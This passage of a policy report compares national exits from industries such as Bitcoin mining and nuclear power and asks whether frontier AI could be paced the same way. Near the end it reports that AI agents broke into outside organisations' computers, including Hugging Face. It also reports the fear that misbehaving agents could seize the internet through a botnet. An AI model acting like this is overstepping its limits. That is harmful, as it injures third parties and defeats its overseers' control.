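The courts also stopped enforcing mining contracts. In one case a company sued for 5.3 million yuan in lost mining income after power cuts had stopped its machines. The court dismissed the claim, ruling that the contract was void because mining wasted energy. China's highest court publicised the ruling in 2023 as an example for other judges. Anyone who paid a supplier or landlord to help with mining now risked losing the money.

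The authorities kept looking for miners after the first closures. In November 2021 the planning agency said it would focus its crackdown on industrial-scale mining and mining by state-owned bodies, according to China Daily. The following year the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) told data-centre operators to inspect their own sites and sign pledges not to mine. The planning agency also put mining on its list of obsolete industries, although Forkast noted that the agency set no deadline for eliminating it.

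There is no sign that the government compensated the miners, whereas Germany paid its nuclear companies €2.4 billion. Unlike reactor owners, though, the miners could at least take their machines abroad. Local governments may have done better than the miners, since the authorities planned new data centres to make up for the provinces' lost mining revenue, according to Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it’s for real)*.

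### Why Beijing banned it

The planning agency's stated reason was that mining used a lot of energy, caused high carbon emissions and contributed little to the economy. The central bank, the People's Bank of China, gave financial reasons separately. Its *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, dated 15 September, blamed virtual currencies for encouraging gambling, fraud, pyramid schemes and money laundering. The notice outlawed cryptocurrency trading services and ordered officials to monitor mining.

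Carbon emissions alone do not explain the ban, because Sichuan closed mines that ran largely on hydropower. Only some of that power could have replaced coal elsewhere, because the rainy season produced a surplus of electricity, which was partly why it was cheap. HKU Business School's *Reinstate crypto mining to facilitate China's transition to carbon neutrality* argues that, with well-designed electricity prices, mining could support renewable power and reduce emissions.

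Analysts often add two motives that the government did not state. One is capital flight. China limits how much money people may take out of the country, but a miner can pay for electricity in yuan and sell the resulting bitcoins abroad for dollars. The foreign-exchange regulator, which enforces those limits, signed the central bank's notice, but so did nine other bodies, so its signature is only weak evidence for this motive.

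The other suspected motive is control of money. *A Chat about Fintech in 2021*, by the lawyers Quan, Liao and colleagues (2021), describes how China promoted its own digital currency, the digital yuan, in the same year that it drove out private ones. Both motives explain the ban on trading better than the ban on mining. Closing a mine in Sichuan does not stop anyone in Shanghai from buying bitcoins, so energy was probably the main reason for closing the mines.

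### How much mining stopped

The best-known estimates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, where Rauchs worked:

| Month | China's estimated share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining had fallen by more than a third before the ban, as mining grew faster in other countries. The drop after the ban and the later recovery were both less sharp than they look in the data, where Chinese mining appears to stop completely for two months and then suddenly return to a fifth of the world's total.

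Most miners work through pools, which combine miners' computing power and share the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few pools recorded the internet addresses of the miners who connected to them and reported the totals for each country. The researchers assumed that all other mining had the same distribution across countries. Their sample covered only 32% to 38% of world mining, and most of it came from pools that once had their headquarters in China.

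The larger problem is that a miner can connect through a server in another country and appear to be there. The data showed 3.1% of world mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mining. Using a distant server normally has a disadvantage, because it delays a miner's results and a late result may earn nothing. After a ban, staying hidden matters more to miners than the delay.

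Nobody could have built secret sites for a fifth of the world's mining in one month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that many miners never stopped, but used foreign servers to hide their location in July and August, then switched to servers inside China as they grew more confident. If so, China's true share in those months was well above zero. It was still much lower than before the ban, because total mining worldwide had collapsed, and disguising where miners are does not change that total.

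### Where the mining went

The world's Bitcoin mining power fell to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s) on 27 June 2021. The research firm K33's *The U.S. becomes the world's largest bitcoin miner* (2021) put the loss at more than half of the world total. About six months later, on 21 December, the total was back to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s.

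They had a strong incentive to do so. The Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that new coins appear at a roughly steady rate, however many machines are running. When the Chinese machines shut down, the remaining miners each received a larger share of the same reward. The price of bitcoin was also rising, and K33 called 2021 a very lucrative year for miners.

The United States gained the most. Its share of global Bitcoin mining rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August, according to Rauchs, and to 37.8% the following January. Chinese miners did not account for all of this increase, because American mining had already grown by two thirds between January and June. Kazakhstan's share rose from 8.2% to 18.1% between April and August. Then power cuts and an internet shutdown interrupted mining, and the government raised taxes and pursued unregistered miners. By January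 2022, the country's share had fallen to 13.2%.

Moving the mines may also have increased their pollution. The Cambridge researchers cite a study by de Vries and colleagues that found the ban had increased Bitcoin's environmental footprint. Beijing could still count the ban as a success for its own energy targets, since the relocated mines no longer used Chinese electricity.

### Hidden mining in China

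Miners who stayed in China used electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over many small sites. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported that by 2025 individuals and companies were taking advantage of cheap power and a data-centre boom in energy-rich provinces to mine Bitcoin.

The Cambridge series ends in January 2022, so the later figures come from Hashrate Index, a site run by the mining services company Luxor. The site combines pool data with machine sales and use of the software that runs the machines, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Luxor has a commercial interest in the industry, but the estimates depend less on internet addresses because they use several kinds of data. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14.1%, or about 145 EH/s, in the last quarter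 of 2025, third behind the United States and Russia.

Sales figures support the idea of a revival, and they don't rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*.

In October 2025, Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported rumours of police raids in Xinjiang. According to Philpot's first-quarter *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), shutdowns there in December took about 400,000 machines offline, and China's share of global hashrate fell to 11.7%. Philpot's third-quarter update (2026) estimates the share at 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s.

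Philpot attributes the latest decline in Chinese mining to enforcement in Xinjiang, but low bitcoin prices may have contributed just as much. World mining fell by 12% between the first and third quarters of 2026 because bitcoin had lost about half its value, and Chinese mining fell by 8% over the same period.

The hidden industry may now make more guesses per second than the legal one did. World mining before the ban was around 200 EH/s, so China's 46% share would have been about 90 EH/s, compared with an estimated 115 EH/s in 2026. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different methods and modern machines need much less electricity per guess. Still, five years of enforcement have not removed the industry, even though the government controls the power companies, the banks and the courts.

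### What carries over to AI

China's ban is good evidence that a government can quickly close a profitable computing industry, even one in which its country leads the world. Large mines needed a lot of electricity, which the state could cut off, so officials did not at first need to find every chip. The AI industry also needs a lot of electricity, but its owners are richer and have more political influence than the miners had.

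China's ban reduced worldwide Bitcoin mining only briefly. This mattered little to the Chinese government, which mainly wanted to save energy and protect finance at home. It would matter much more to a government that closed its AI laboratories for fear of a worldwide disaster, since the danger would remain if the work moved abroad. Rivals might also gain customers and staff, much as American miners gained a larger share of mining rewards.

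Miners can probably hide more easily than AI developers could. Each mining machine can work almost alone, so an owner can scatter thousands of them, whereas companies usually train frontier models on many chips that constantly exchange data.

The case is much weaker evidence that China would want to give up AI. China Justice Observer reports that the authorities behind the September notice thought mining did little for industrial development or for scientific and technological progress. Mining does not meet the definition of a strategic industry used for the other cases. Beijing treats AI as strategic, and it already took that view of the infrastructure AI needs, calling data centres and 5G networks "strategic resources" in a plan for their green development. While banning mining, officials told local governments to distinguish it from cloud computing and big data, which the officials wanted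 to keep.

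## What made the exits possible

China's government thought Bitcoin mining did little for the country, while Germany closed reactors that still made money. Exits this different are unlikely to share one cause, but some conditions recur. Comparing these countries with others that faced a similar choice but stayed in the industry helps show which conditions mattered.

| What the country gave up | Main reason | Substitute | What rivals or neighbours did | Treatment of the losers | Did it last? |
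|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: 17 working reactors | Fear of an accident | Coal, imports, renewables | France kept its reactors | €2.4 billion for the owners | Yes, so far |
| Other nuclear phase-outs: some or all reactors | Fear of an accident | Imports, gas, renewables | Most kept theirs | Many owners could run their plants for decades more | Mostly reversed |
| Australia: mass production of cars | Cost | Imported cars | Kept making cars | Redundancy pay and A$380 million in support | Yes |
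| United States: supersonic airliner | Cost and noise | Ordinary jets | Britain, France and the Soviet Union flew theirs | Compensation for manufacturers and airlines | Yes |
| United States: plutonium reprocessing | Fear that nuclear weapons would spread | Fresh uranium | Main allies carried on | Government promised to take the utilities' spent fuel | In practice, though Reagan lifted the policy |
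| United States: biological weapons | Little military use | Nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union expanded its programme in secret | No private owners | Yes |
| Sweden: atomic bomb | Cost and a divided governing party | American protection, expected but not promised | The Soviet Union kept its bombs | The armed services spent the money on other weapons | Yes |
| China: Bitcoin mining | Energy use | None needed | Miners elsewhere expanded | No sign of compensation | Partly |

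### Poor returns and ready substitutes

The return was poor or doubtful in five of the eight rows. The exceptions are the two rows on nuclear power and the one on Bitcoin mining, which was profitable for the miners if not for the state. In his survey for Verfassungsblog, Maas lists features that seem to have made restraint easier in the past, including a long development period with uncertain benefits and nothing profitable to sell in the meantime. The supersonic airliner fits this description, and so does the Swedish bomb, which would have had no deterrent value until it was finished.

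But governments often keep projects with poor returns. Britain and France finished Concorde, and France kept its breeder reactor going through years of technical trouble. A government loses little by abandoning such a project, but something else usually has to force politicians to decide.

Nearly every country in the table also had a substitute. So did many countries that kept their reactors, since any country with nuclear power can burn gas or coal instead. The important difference seems to be whether the substitute is large enough and available soon enough, and France is the best case for checking this.

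### France after Fukushima

Fukushima frightened people in France as well as Germany. In June 2011 the pollster Ifop found that about three quarters of French people wanted to leave nuclear power, most of them over 25 to 30 years. That November the Socialists and the Greens agreed to close 24 reactors by 2025 if they won the coming elections. They won, and the Greens joined the cabinet. A 2015 law set the weaker goal of cutting nuclear power's share of electricity from about three quarters to half by 2025.

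| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors before Fukushima | 17 | 58 |
| Share of electricity in 2010 | about 22% | about 75% |
| Earlier law to end nuclear power | 2002 | none |
| Reactors closed since | 17 | 2 |

In 2017 the environment minister, Nicolas Hulot, said France could not meet the deadline without burning more fossil fuel. In 2019 parliament moved the deadline to 2035, and in 2023 it dropped the target. By then President Emmanuel Macron had announced plans for six new reactors.

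France also had public worry after the accident and Greens in government, yet it kept its reactors, so those conditions were not enough for an exit. The clearest difference between the two countries is scale. Germany's 17 reactors produced roughly 140 terawatt-hours in 2010, which other German plants, new wind and solar farms and imports from neighbouring countries could replace over the next 12 years. French reactors produced roughly 410 terawatt-hours a year, about three times as much. France had few coal plants to fall back on, and the neighbours it would have needed to import from normally bought electricity from France.

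This dependence resulted from a huge building programme that the French government began after the 1973 oil crisis, without public or parliamentary debate, according to the nuclear case study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). The state also owned about 85% of EDF, which ran all the reactors, so an exit would have meant closing its own profitable plants.

Because Germany had already passed an exit law, a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of that law from the effect of scale. The other phase-outs suggest that scale mattered a lot. Germany, Italy and Taiwan, which closed all their reactors, got less than a third of their electricity from nuclear power when they decided to give it up. In Sweden the share rose above 40%, and the phase-out closed only two of twelve reactors.

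### The American car rescue of 2009

In December 2008 General Motors and Chrysler were weeks from running out of cash. The Senate voted 52 to 35 for a rescue bill, but it needed 60 votes. President George W. Bush then offered the companies $17.4 billion from a fund that Congress had created for banks. Barack Obama's administration put in much more and took both companies through bankruptcy in 2009. Federal support for the two car makers and their finance companies reached about $80 billion, and by the end of 2014 the Treasury had recovered all but about $9 billion.

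| | United States, 2009 | Australia, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles sold in a year | about 10 million | about 1 million |
| Unemployment | above 9% | below 6% |
| Cost of keeping the plants | about US$9 billion once, after repayments | about A$825 million extra every year, on the Productivity Commission's example |
| Cost per resident | about US$30 once | about A$36 every year |

The recession was one difference between the United States, where the government paid to support its carmakers, and Australia, where it refused. Laid-off American workers would have had little chance of finding other jobs. Michigan and Ohio also counted for a lot in presidential elections. The size of the losses cannot explain the two decisions, because GM lost about $31 billion in 2008 and the US government still paid. The share of people who depended on the industry cannot explain them either, since vehicle and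 parts makers employed very roughly one resident in 500 in each country.

The money could also do more for GM than for Holden. GM had a market of ten million cars and its own engineers, and it could plausibly return to profit once it had shed its debts, closed plants and dropped brands such as Pontiac. Holden was a branch of GM with plants too small to compete, and it would have needed the subsidy again the following year. GM decided to close those plants four years after its own rescue.

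This fits the argument of *When does industrial policy fail and when can it succeed?* (Garcia Calvo and Hancké, 2025) that government support for an industry can work if the country has either companies able to make good use of it or suitable institutions for research, training and finance. The government can then supply whichever is missing, but it will almost certainly fail if it has to create both. Australia had decent institutions, but the companies that would have used the money took their main decisions in Detroit and Japan.

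The rescue was still a gamble, because Washington committed about $260 per resident without knowing how much it would get back. The comparison suggests that governments abandon an industry when they see no end to the payments, and that current losses matter less.

### Accidents and organised opposition

The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl badly hurt nuclear power. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two thirds opposed it by 1984. CNAS also cites a statistical analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide.

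The accident probably did not cause all of that fall. American reactors had been getting more expensive since around 1970, as regulators tightened the safety rules and sometimes changed them during construction. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The United States almost stopped building reactors without deciding to give up nuclear power, which still supplies about a fifth of its electricity.

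An accident does not always lead to an exit, even in the country where it happens. Japan switched off all its reactors after Fukushima but has since restarted some of them. An accident is not necessary either. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years from about 1999, although the crops had caused no disaster.

Germany had a party founded partly to end nuclear power. It had already passed one exit law and was threatening Merkel's party in state elections when the Fukushima accident happened. Opponents had allies inside government in most of the other cases too. Taiwan's governing party had opposed nuclear power since it was founded, and Nixon's White House advisers wanted to end the biological weapons programme.

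The researcher Charlie Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of Germany's nuclear exit by 10 to 30 percentage points, the chance that Sweden would give up its bomb programme by 1 to 15 points, and the chance of Europe's halt on genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 points. These are personal judgements. Harrison spent only a few hours on most of the case studies and says he may have missed important history. He also discloses that he has taken part in protests about AI.

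His original measure was also flawed. It was 100% minus the chance that the exit would have happened without protests, which assumes that the protests made the exit certain. A reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been likely, so this method exaggerates the effect of protests by an unknown amount. Harrison then redefined the measure as the chance of an exit with protests minus the chance without them. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe either number, and for Germany in 2011 it is hard even to separate the effect of the protests from that of the accident that set them off.

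Another critic objected that none of these movements had faced companies ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replied that Germany's 2010 extension was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to the energy companies. Those profits gave the companies a strong motive to fight, but the figure isn't evidence that they spent a similar amount on lobbying.

### Norms, scientists and cautious regulators

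Some valuable technologies stall without any government closing an industry. Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*.

Heninger starts with a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour for American nuclear power, about 80% of which is construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price, which would cut the construction cost from $120 to $30 and the total to $60. After comparing this with other estimates, he settles on a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour over coal. If a fifth of American electricity moved from coal to cheap nuclear power, the country would save $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution.

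This is close to an upper limit, because the United States has already replaced much of its coal with gas. In the comparison with gas, Heninger finds almost no direct saving and about 2,000 avoided deaths a year. For Italy, he uses a pro-nuclear government's figure of more than €50 billion for the cost of leaving nuclear power, or about €1.8 billion a year.

The second study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), concerns a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Heninger estimates that the plan would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and benefit the world by $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Until 2006, the idea was largely taboo among scientists, who published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and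 by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year.

Outdoor geoengineering experiments remained very difficult to carry out. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so funding is scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against two planned experiments that never took place. Opposition to the experiments keeps researchers from measuring the risks, which makes governments reluctant to use the method.

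In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes an estimate that such trials could have brought forward the licensing of Covid-19 vaccines by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. The first Covid-19 challenge trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Ethics boards had long made these trials rare, partly because of public anger at earlier medical experiments.

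Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from all three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. He thinks social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would be fined and lose its standing in medicine. But norms differ between countries, as France's and Italy's do on nuclear power. Scientists have the most influence early on, when the field is small and politicians rely on them to say what is acceptable.

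He also points to regulators' incentives. People blame a regulator who approves something that goes wrong, but hardly anyone notices the benefits of a good approval or the harm from a mistaken refusal. A regulator can therefore hold back something worth billions without suffering for it. This helps explain the slow decline of American reactor building but explains national exits less well, because the politicians who close an industry also have to answer for lost jobs and higher bills.

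Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone could have captured the value in the three cases. Cheaper and cleaner electricity would have helped millions of people a little, without making any one company much richer. Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by selling their vaccines two months earlier. The gap between private and total benefit is widest for geoengineering. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year after costs, at most a hundredth of the benefit to the world. The incentive that governments resisted was therefore much smaller than the headline figures.

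This objection is serious, but it is weaker against the German case. The four companies that owned most of the reactors stood to earn the profits from the extra years themselves, and they still lost.

### Compensation

Germany paid its reactor owners, and Congress compensated the companies that had invested in the supersonic airliner. Research on coal suggests that such payments are normal when a large industry has to close early. Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, studied 43 countries that had promised to stop burning coal for power by a set date. Every country with a large coal fleet and an ambitious promise had a plan to compensate those who would lose out. Countries with small fleets planned to pay less than $2 billion each, or nothing.

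The coal exit plans whose cost could be estimated came to about $209 billion, with five countries accounting for more than 95%. Germany alone planned $66 billion, many times what it paid for its nuclear exit. Coal supports whole mining regions, and over half the money outside the large international partnerships goes to regional development. About 23% goes to coal companies and only 6% to unemployment benefits and retraining. Governments seem to pay mainly the people who could block the exit, such as regional politicians and company owners.

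The pattern is consistent with the claim in the paper's title that compensation is necessary, but doesn't prove it. Most of the closures have been promised but not yet carried out, and a government may pay because it can afford to. China closed its Bitcoin mines without any known payment. The miners had no court or party that could have stopped the ban, so compensation may be necessary only where the losers have some power.

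### Decision points and lock-in

Exits also went faster when few people had to agree. Nixon ended the biological weapons programme with a memorandum, and South Korea's president announced a nuclear phase-out without passing a law. Maas similarly lists control by a single strong institution among the features that helped earlier restraint.

The same power makes an exit easy to undo. South Korea's next president dropped the phase-out after five years, and Reagan lifted Carter's deferral of reprocessing less than five years after it began. The same power can also save an industry, as when Bush found money for the car makers after the Senate had refused it. Having few decision points makes any sudden change easier, so it helps an exit begin but does little to make it last.

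Lock-in mainly helps an exit last, by making the industry harder to rebuild. Australia's suppliers found other customers, and Germany is dismantling its reactors. Lock-in cannot explain why a government left, because plants are dismantled and skills are lost only afterwards.

Researchers who study the decline of industries use the term lock-in for whatever keeps an old industry in place. *Deliberate decline* (Rosenbloom and Rinscheid, 2020) reviews a growing body of work on how governments could phase out carbon-intensive technologies, since new inventions alone will not displace them. The obstacles include money already spent on plants, companies with political influence and customers' habits.

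Trencher, Duygan and colleagues (2025), in *Decline by design*, collected 233 policies of this kind from ten rich or formerly communist countries with high emissions. They distinguish direct policies, such as bans and closing dates, from indirect ones that replace the old technology with a cleaner one, such as a rule that fuel must contain some biofuel. Indirect policies can be easier to pass because they promise new jobs and provoke less resistance. The count excludes policies that promote a new technology without making it displace the old one, such as ordinary subsidies for electric cars, which some households have used to buy a second car.

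There was little evidence that direct policies cut emissions more than indirect ones. How strict a policy was, how fast it worked and how much of the country it covered mattered more. The emissions estimates came largely from governments' own climate reports, so they may be optimistic.

Trencher and colleagues also note that the industries in earlier historical studies declined largely because markets and society had changed, while governments sped up the decline or made it permanent. This fits Australian car making and American reprocessing, but it fits Germany's reactors badly because they were still profitable when the government closed them.

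### How often countries leave

All these conditions come from cases chosen because a country had left or held back. AI Impacts looks for technologies that people resisted by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing. Maas has a list of about 160 candidates. Such lists show that restraint happens, but not how often. Twenty exits would be a high rate if 25 countries had faced the choice and a very low one if a thousand had. Maas has argued that forgotten exits make restraint look rarer than it was, but adding them would still not give a rate without a count of the countries that stayed.

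Finding what made the exits possible also requires studying countries that kept their strategic industries, since they might all have had a substitute too. Garcia Calvo and Hancké study failures of industrial policy alongside successes for much the same reason.

For nuclear power it is possible to count both groups. By the end of 2025 about 36 countries, including Taiwan, had run nuclear power stations. The rate of exit depends heavily on what counts as leaving:

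| What counts as an exit | Countries | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| The government adopted a phase-out | 8 | 22% |
| It adopted one and all the reactors closed | 3 | 8% |
| All the reactors closed and the policy is intact | 1 | 3% |

The eight are Germany and the seven countries that reversed, weakened or are still debating their phase-outs. Adding the Netherlands, which planned to close its plants in the 1990s, and Lithuania, which closed its own as a condition of joining the European Union, would raise the first figure to 28%. The count excludes Austria because it never switched its reactor on.

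These 36 countries have run reactors for a combined total of about 1,700 years, so on average a country decided to leave about once in every 200 years of operation. The decisions came in clusters after accidents, so the chance was much higher in some years and close to zero in most. All eight countries that decided to leave were democracies at the time. Other countries are still building reactors. AEI's *America’s AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* puts the number under construction worldwide at more than 80.

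The rate looks much higher for nuclear weapons, at roughly three quarters on the broadest list. But that list includes countries that only studied the idea, while the nuclear power count includes only countries that had built a working plant.

Counting countries also gives a small industry the same weight as a large one. About a third of the countries with coal power have both a dated promise to give it up and a plan to compensate those who lose from the exit, but Nacke and colleagues found that these countries own only about 16% of the world's coal plants. China and India, which have the largest coal fleets, have not promised to give up coal power. Similarly, the United States, France and China have nearly half of the world's nuclear reactors, and none of them has ever adopted a national phase-out.

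## Whether domestic conditions for an exit hold for frontier AI

In his survey of abandoned technologies, Maas identifies three features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own. In August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote in Verfassungsblog that these "appear absent or less strong for AI". Four years later, two are still missing and the third has grown.

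| Feature that helped past restraint | An earlier case | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long development, an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell in the meantime | The American supersonic airliner | Absent: companies sell each new model as they build the next |
| One institution in control | American biological weapons | Absent: at least five American companies develop frontier models |
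| Public aversion | German reactors | Growing, though voters have mostly acted against data centres |

The table leaves out two conditions that mattered in the earlier exits: allies inside the government or the industry, and a substitute. The evidence here is mainly American because most of the leading companies are in the United States.

### The money at stake

By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items.

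Germany paid its reactor owners €2.4 billion, or about $2.9 billion at the time. The $3 trillion in AI commitments is roughly a thousand times as large, partly because the American economy is much bigger. The German payment was about 0.07% of a year's national output, while the AI commitments are nearly 10% of America's, a share still about 140 times as large.

The ratio shows how many people would have a reason to fight an exit. Builders, chip makers, power companies and lenders all expect a share of the $3 trillion, whereas four companies owned most of Germany's reactors. It does not show what an exit would cost the government, for several reasons:

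- The companies have not yet spent most of this money and could put some of it to other uses.
- Data centres could go on running today's models if the government banned only more powerful ones.
- Germany paid far less than the owners had hoped to earn, since it owed them nothing for the output they lost when parliament cancelled the extension.

Company valuations are a better guide to what the owners would lose, because they depend on the profits investors expect from future models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a pause reduced those two figures by only a tenth, the owners would lose about $340 billion, more than a hundred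 times the German settlement.

AI investors might not recover much of their money after a ban. American courts, like German ones, seldom award compensation when a regulation only makes a business less valuable. The German court sided with owners who had invested because they trusted a law that parliament had just passed. AI investors have no such law, and Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But investors who cannot expect compensation have more reason to stop a ban from passing. A stock market listing would also spread the shares among pension funds and small savers, which would probably make an exit harder.

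More than a billion people use AI, but a ban on new models would take little from most of them at first, because they would keep the models they already have. Closing a car industry or a power station is different because it takes away something that people use or work in.

Poor returns made several of the earlier exits easy, and they might still do the same for AI. The technology scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row, which is a short record for a company hoping to be worth $2 trillion. If investors lost confidence, the government could slow the industry just by refusing to rescue it, as Australia did with its car makers. Nobody can plan on this, though, and in late 2026 investors were still putting money in.

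### What people tell pollsters

Americans have told pollsters since 2023 that they would support slowing AI, but the level of support varies with the wording of the question. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov polls with different wording found support of around 60%.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The figure combines two very different groups. Someone who wants proof of safety first may be happy for the work to continue in the meantime, and may accept much weaker proof than someone who wants a permanent ban.

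These polls also predate the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of outside organisations. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. Accidents hurt nuclear power badly, even when nobody is known to have died, as at Three Mile Island. The hacking incidents have probably made people more worried about AI, but older polls cannot show by how much.

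Telling a pollster that AI should slow down also takes little commitment. Germany's anti-nuclear movement could take votes from Merkel through the Greens, whereas American supporters of AI restraint have only begun to organise. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, October 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

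### The votes on data centres

Voters have done more about data centres. On 3 November 2026, local ballots across the United States included 41 measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including:

- five complete bans, in California, Florida and Ohio
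- twelve partial bans, some of which cover only large data centres
- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine
- two requirements for voters to approve large projects

They also rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Opponents of data centres won whether they needed a "yes" or a "no", so people's tendency to vote "no" when a ballot question confuses them cannot explain these results. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centres and some other developments. Limits had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year.

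Questions about data centres usually reach the ballot where someone plans to build one and the neighbours object, so the 41 votes don't represent the whole country. Even so, if opinion were evenly divided, almost any sample of 41 disputes would include a few more defeats.

Hostility to data centres is only partly hostility to AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs and local control, but also the rapid expansion of AI. Someone worried about electricity bills might be content for the data centre to be built in the next county, where it could train the same model.

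In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei calls the hostility to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". He thinks AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices, and Anthropic has promised to do so. These payments would provide a rough test of his view. If voters still reject data centres after the companies have covered the increase, electricity prices were not their main objection.

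Local objections to data centres can also grow into a national movement, as objections to nuclear power did in Germany, although the protesters there needed more than two decades to get a party into the national government. Some American politicians already connect these objections with concerns about AI itself. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centres, arguing that it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology.

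A national moratorium on new data centres would restrain frontier AI much more than a ban in one Ohio township, because companies could not simply build in the next township. They could still train new models in their existing data centres. The votes are good evidence that politicians can win support by opposing AI companies, but weaker evidence that voters want to stop companies from developing the next model.

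### Calls for a slowdown from inside the industry

The owners of an industry usually fight its closure, but some of the people who run the leading AI companies have asked the government to help slow their companies down.

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 867 signed by name and 267 anonymously. The total later passed 1,300. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

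The signatories worried that AI may soon automate AI research, with hard-to-predict effects on the speed of progress. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling that speed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They want the tools to exist in case a slowdown "ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Somebody who wants to keep going at full speed for now could sign the statement in good conscience, which may be one reason so many did.

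Pachocki went further a few weeks later. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he believed no company had solved the safety problems well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By then, OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier work because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A company can therefore stop some of this work at short notice, at least for a while.

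Amodei made the fullest case in September. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for changing his mind about the need to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group that behaved as badly but had greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

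1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

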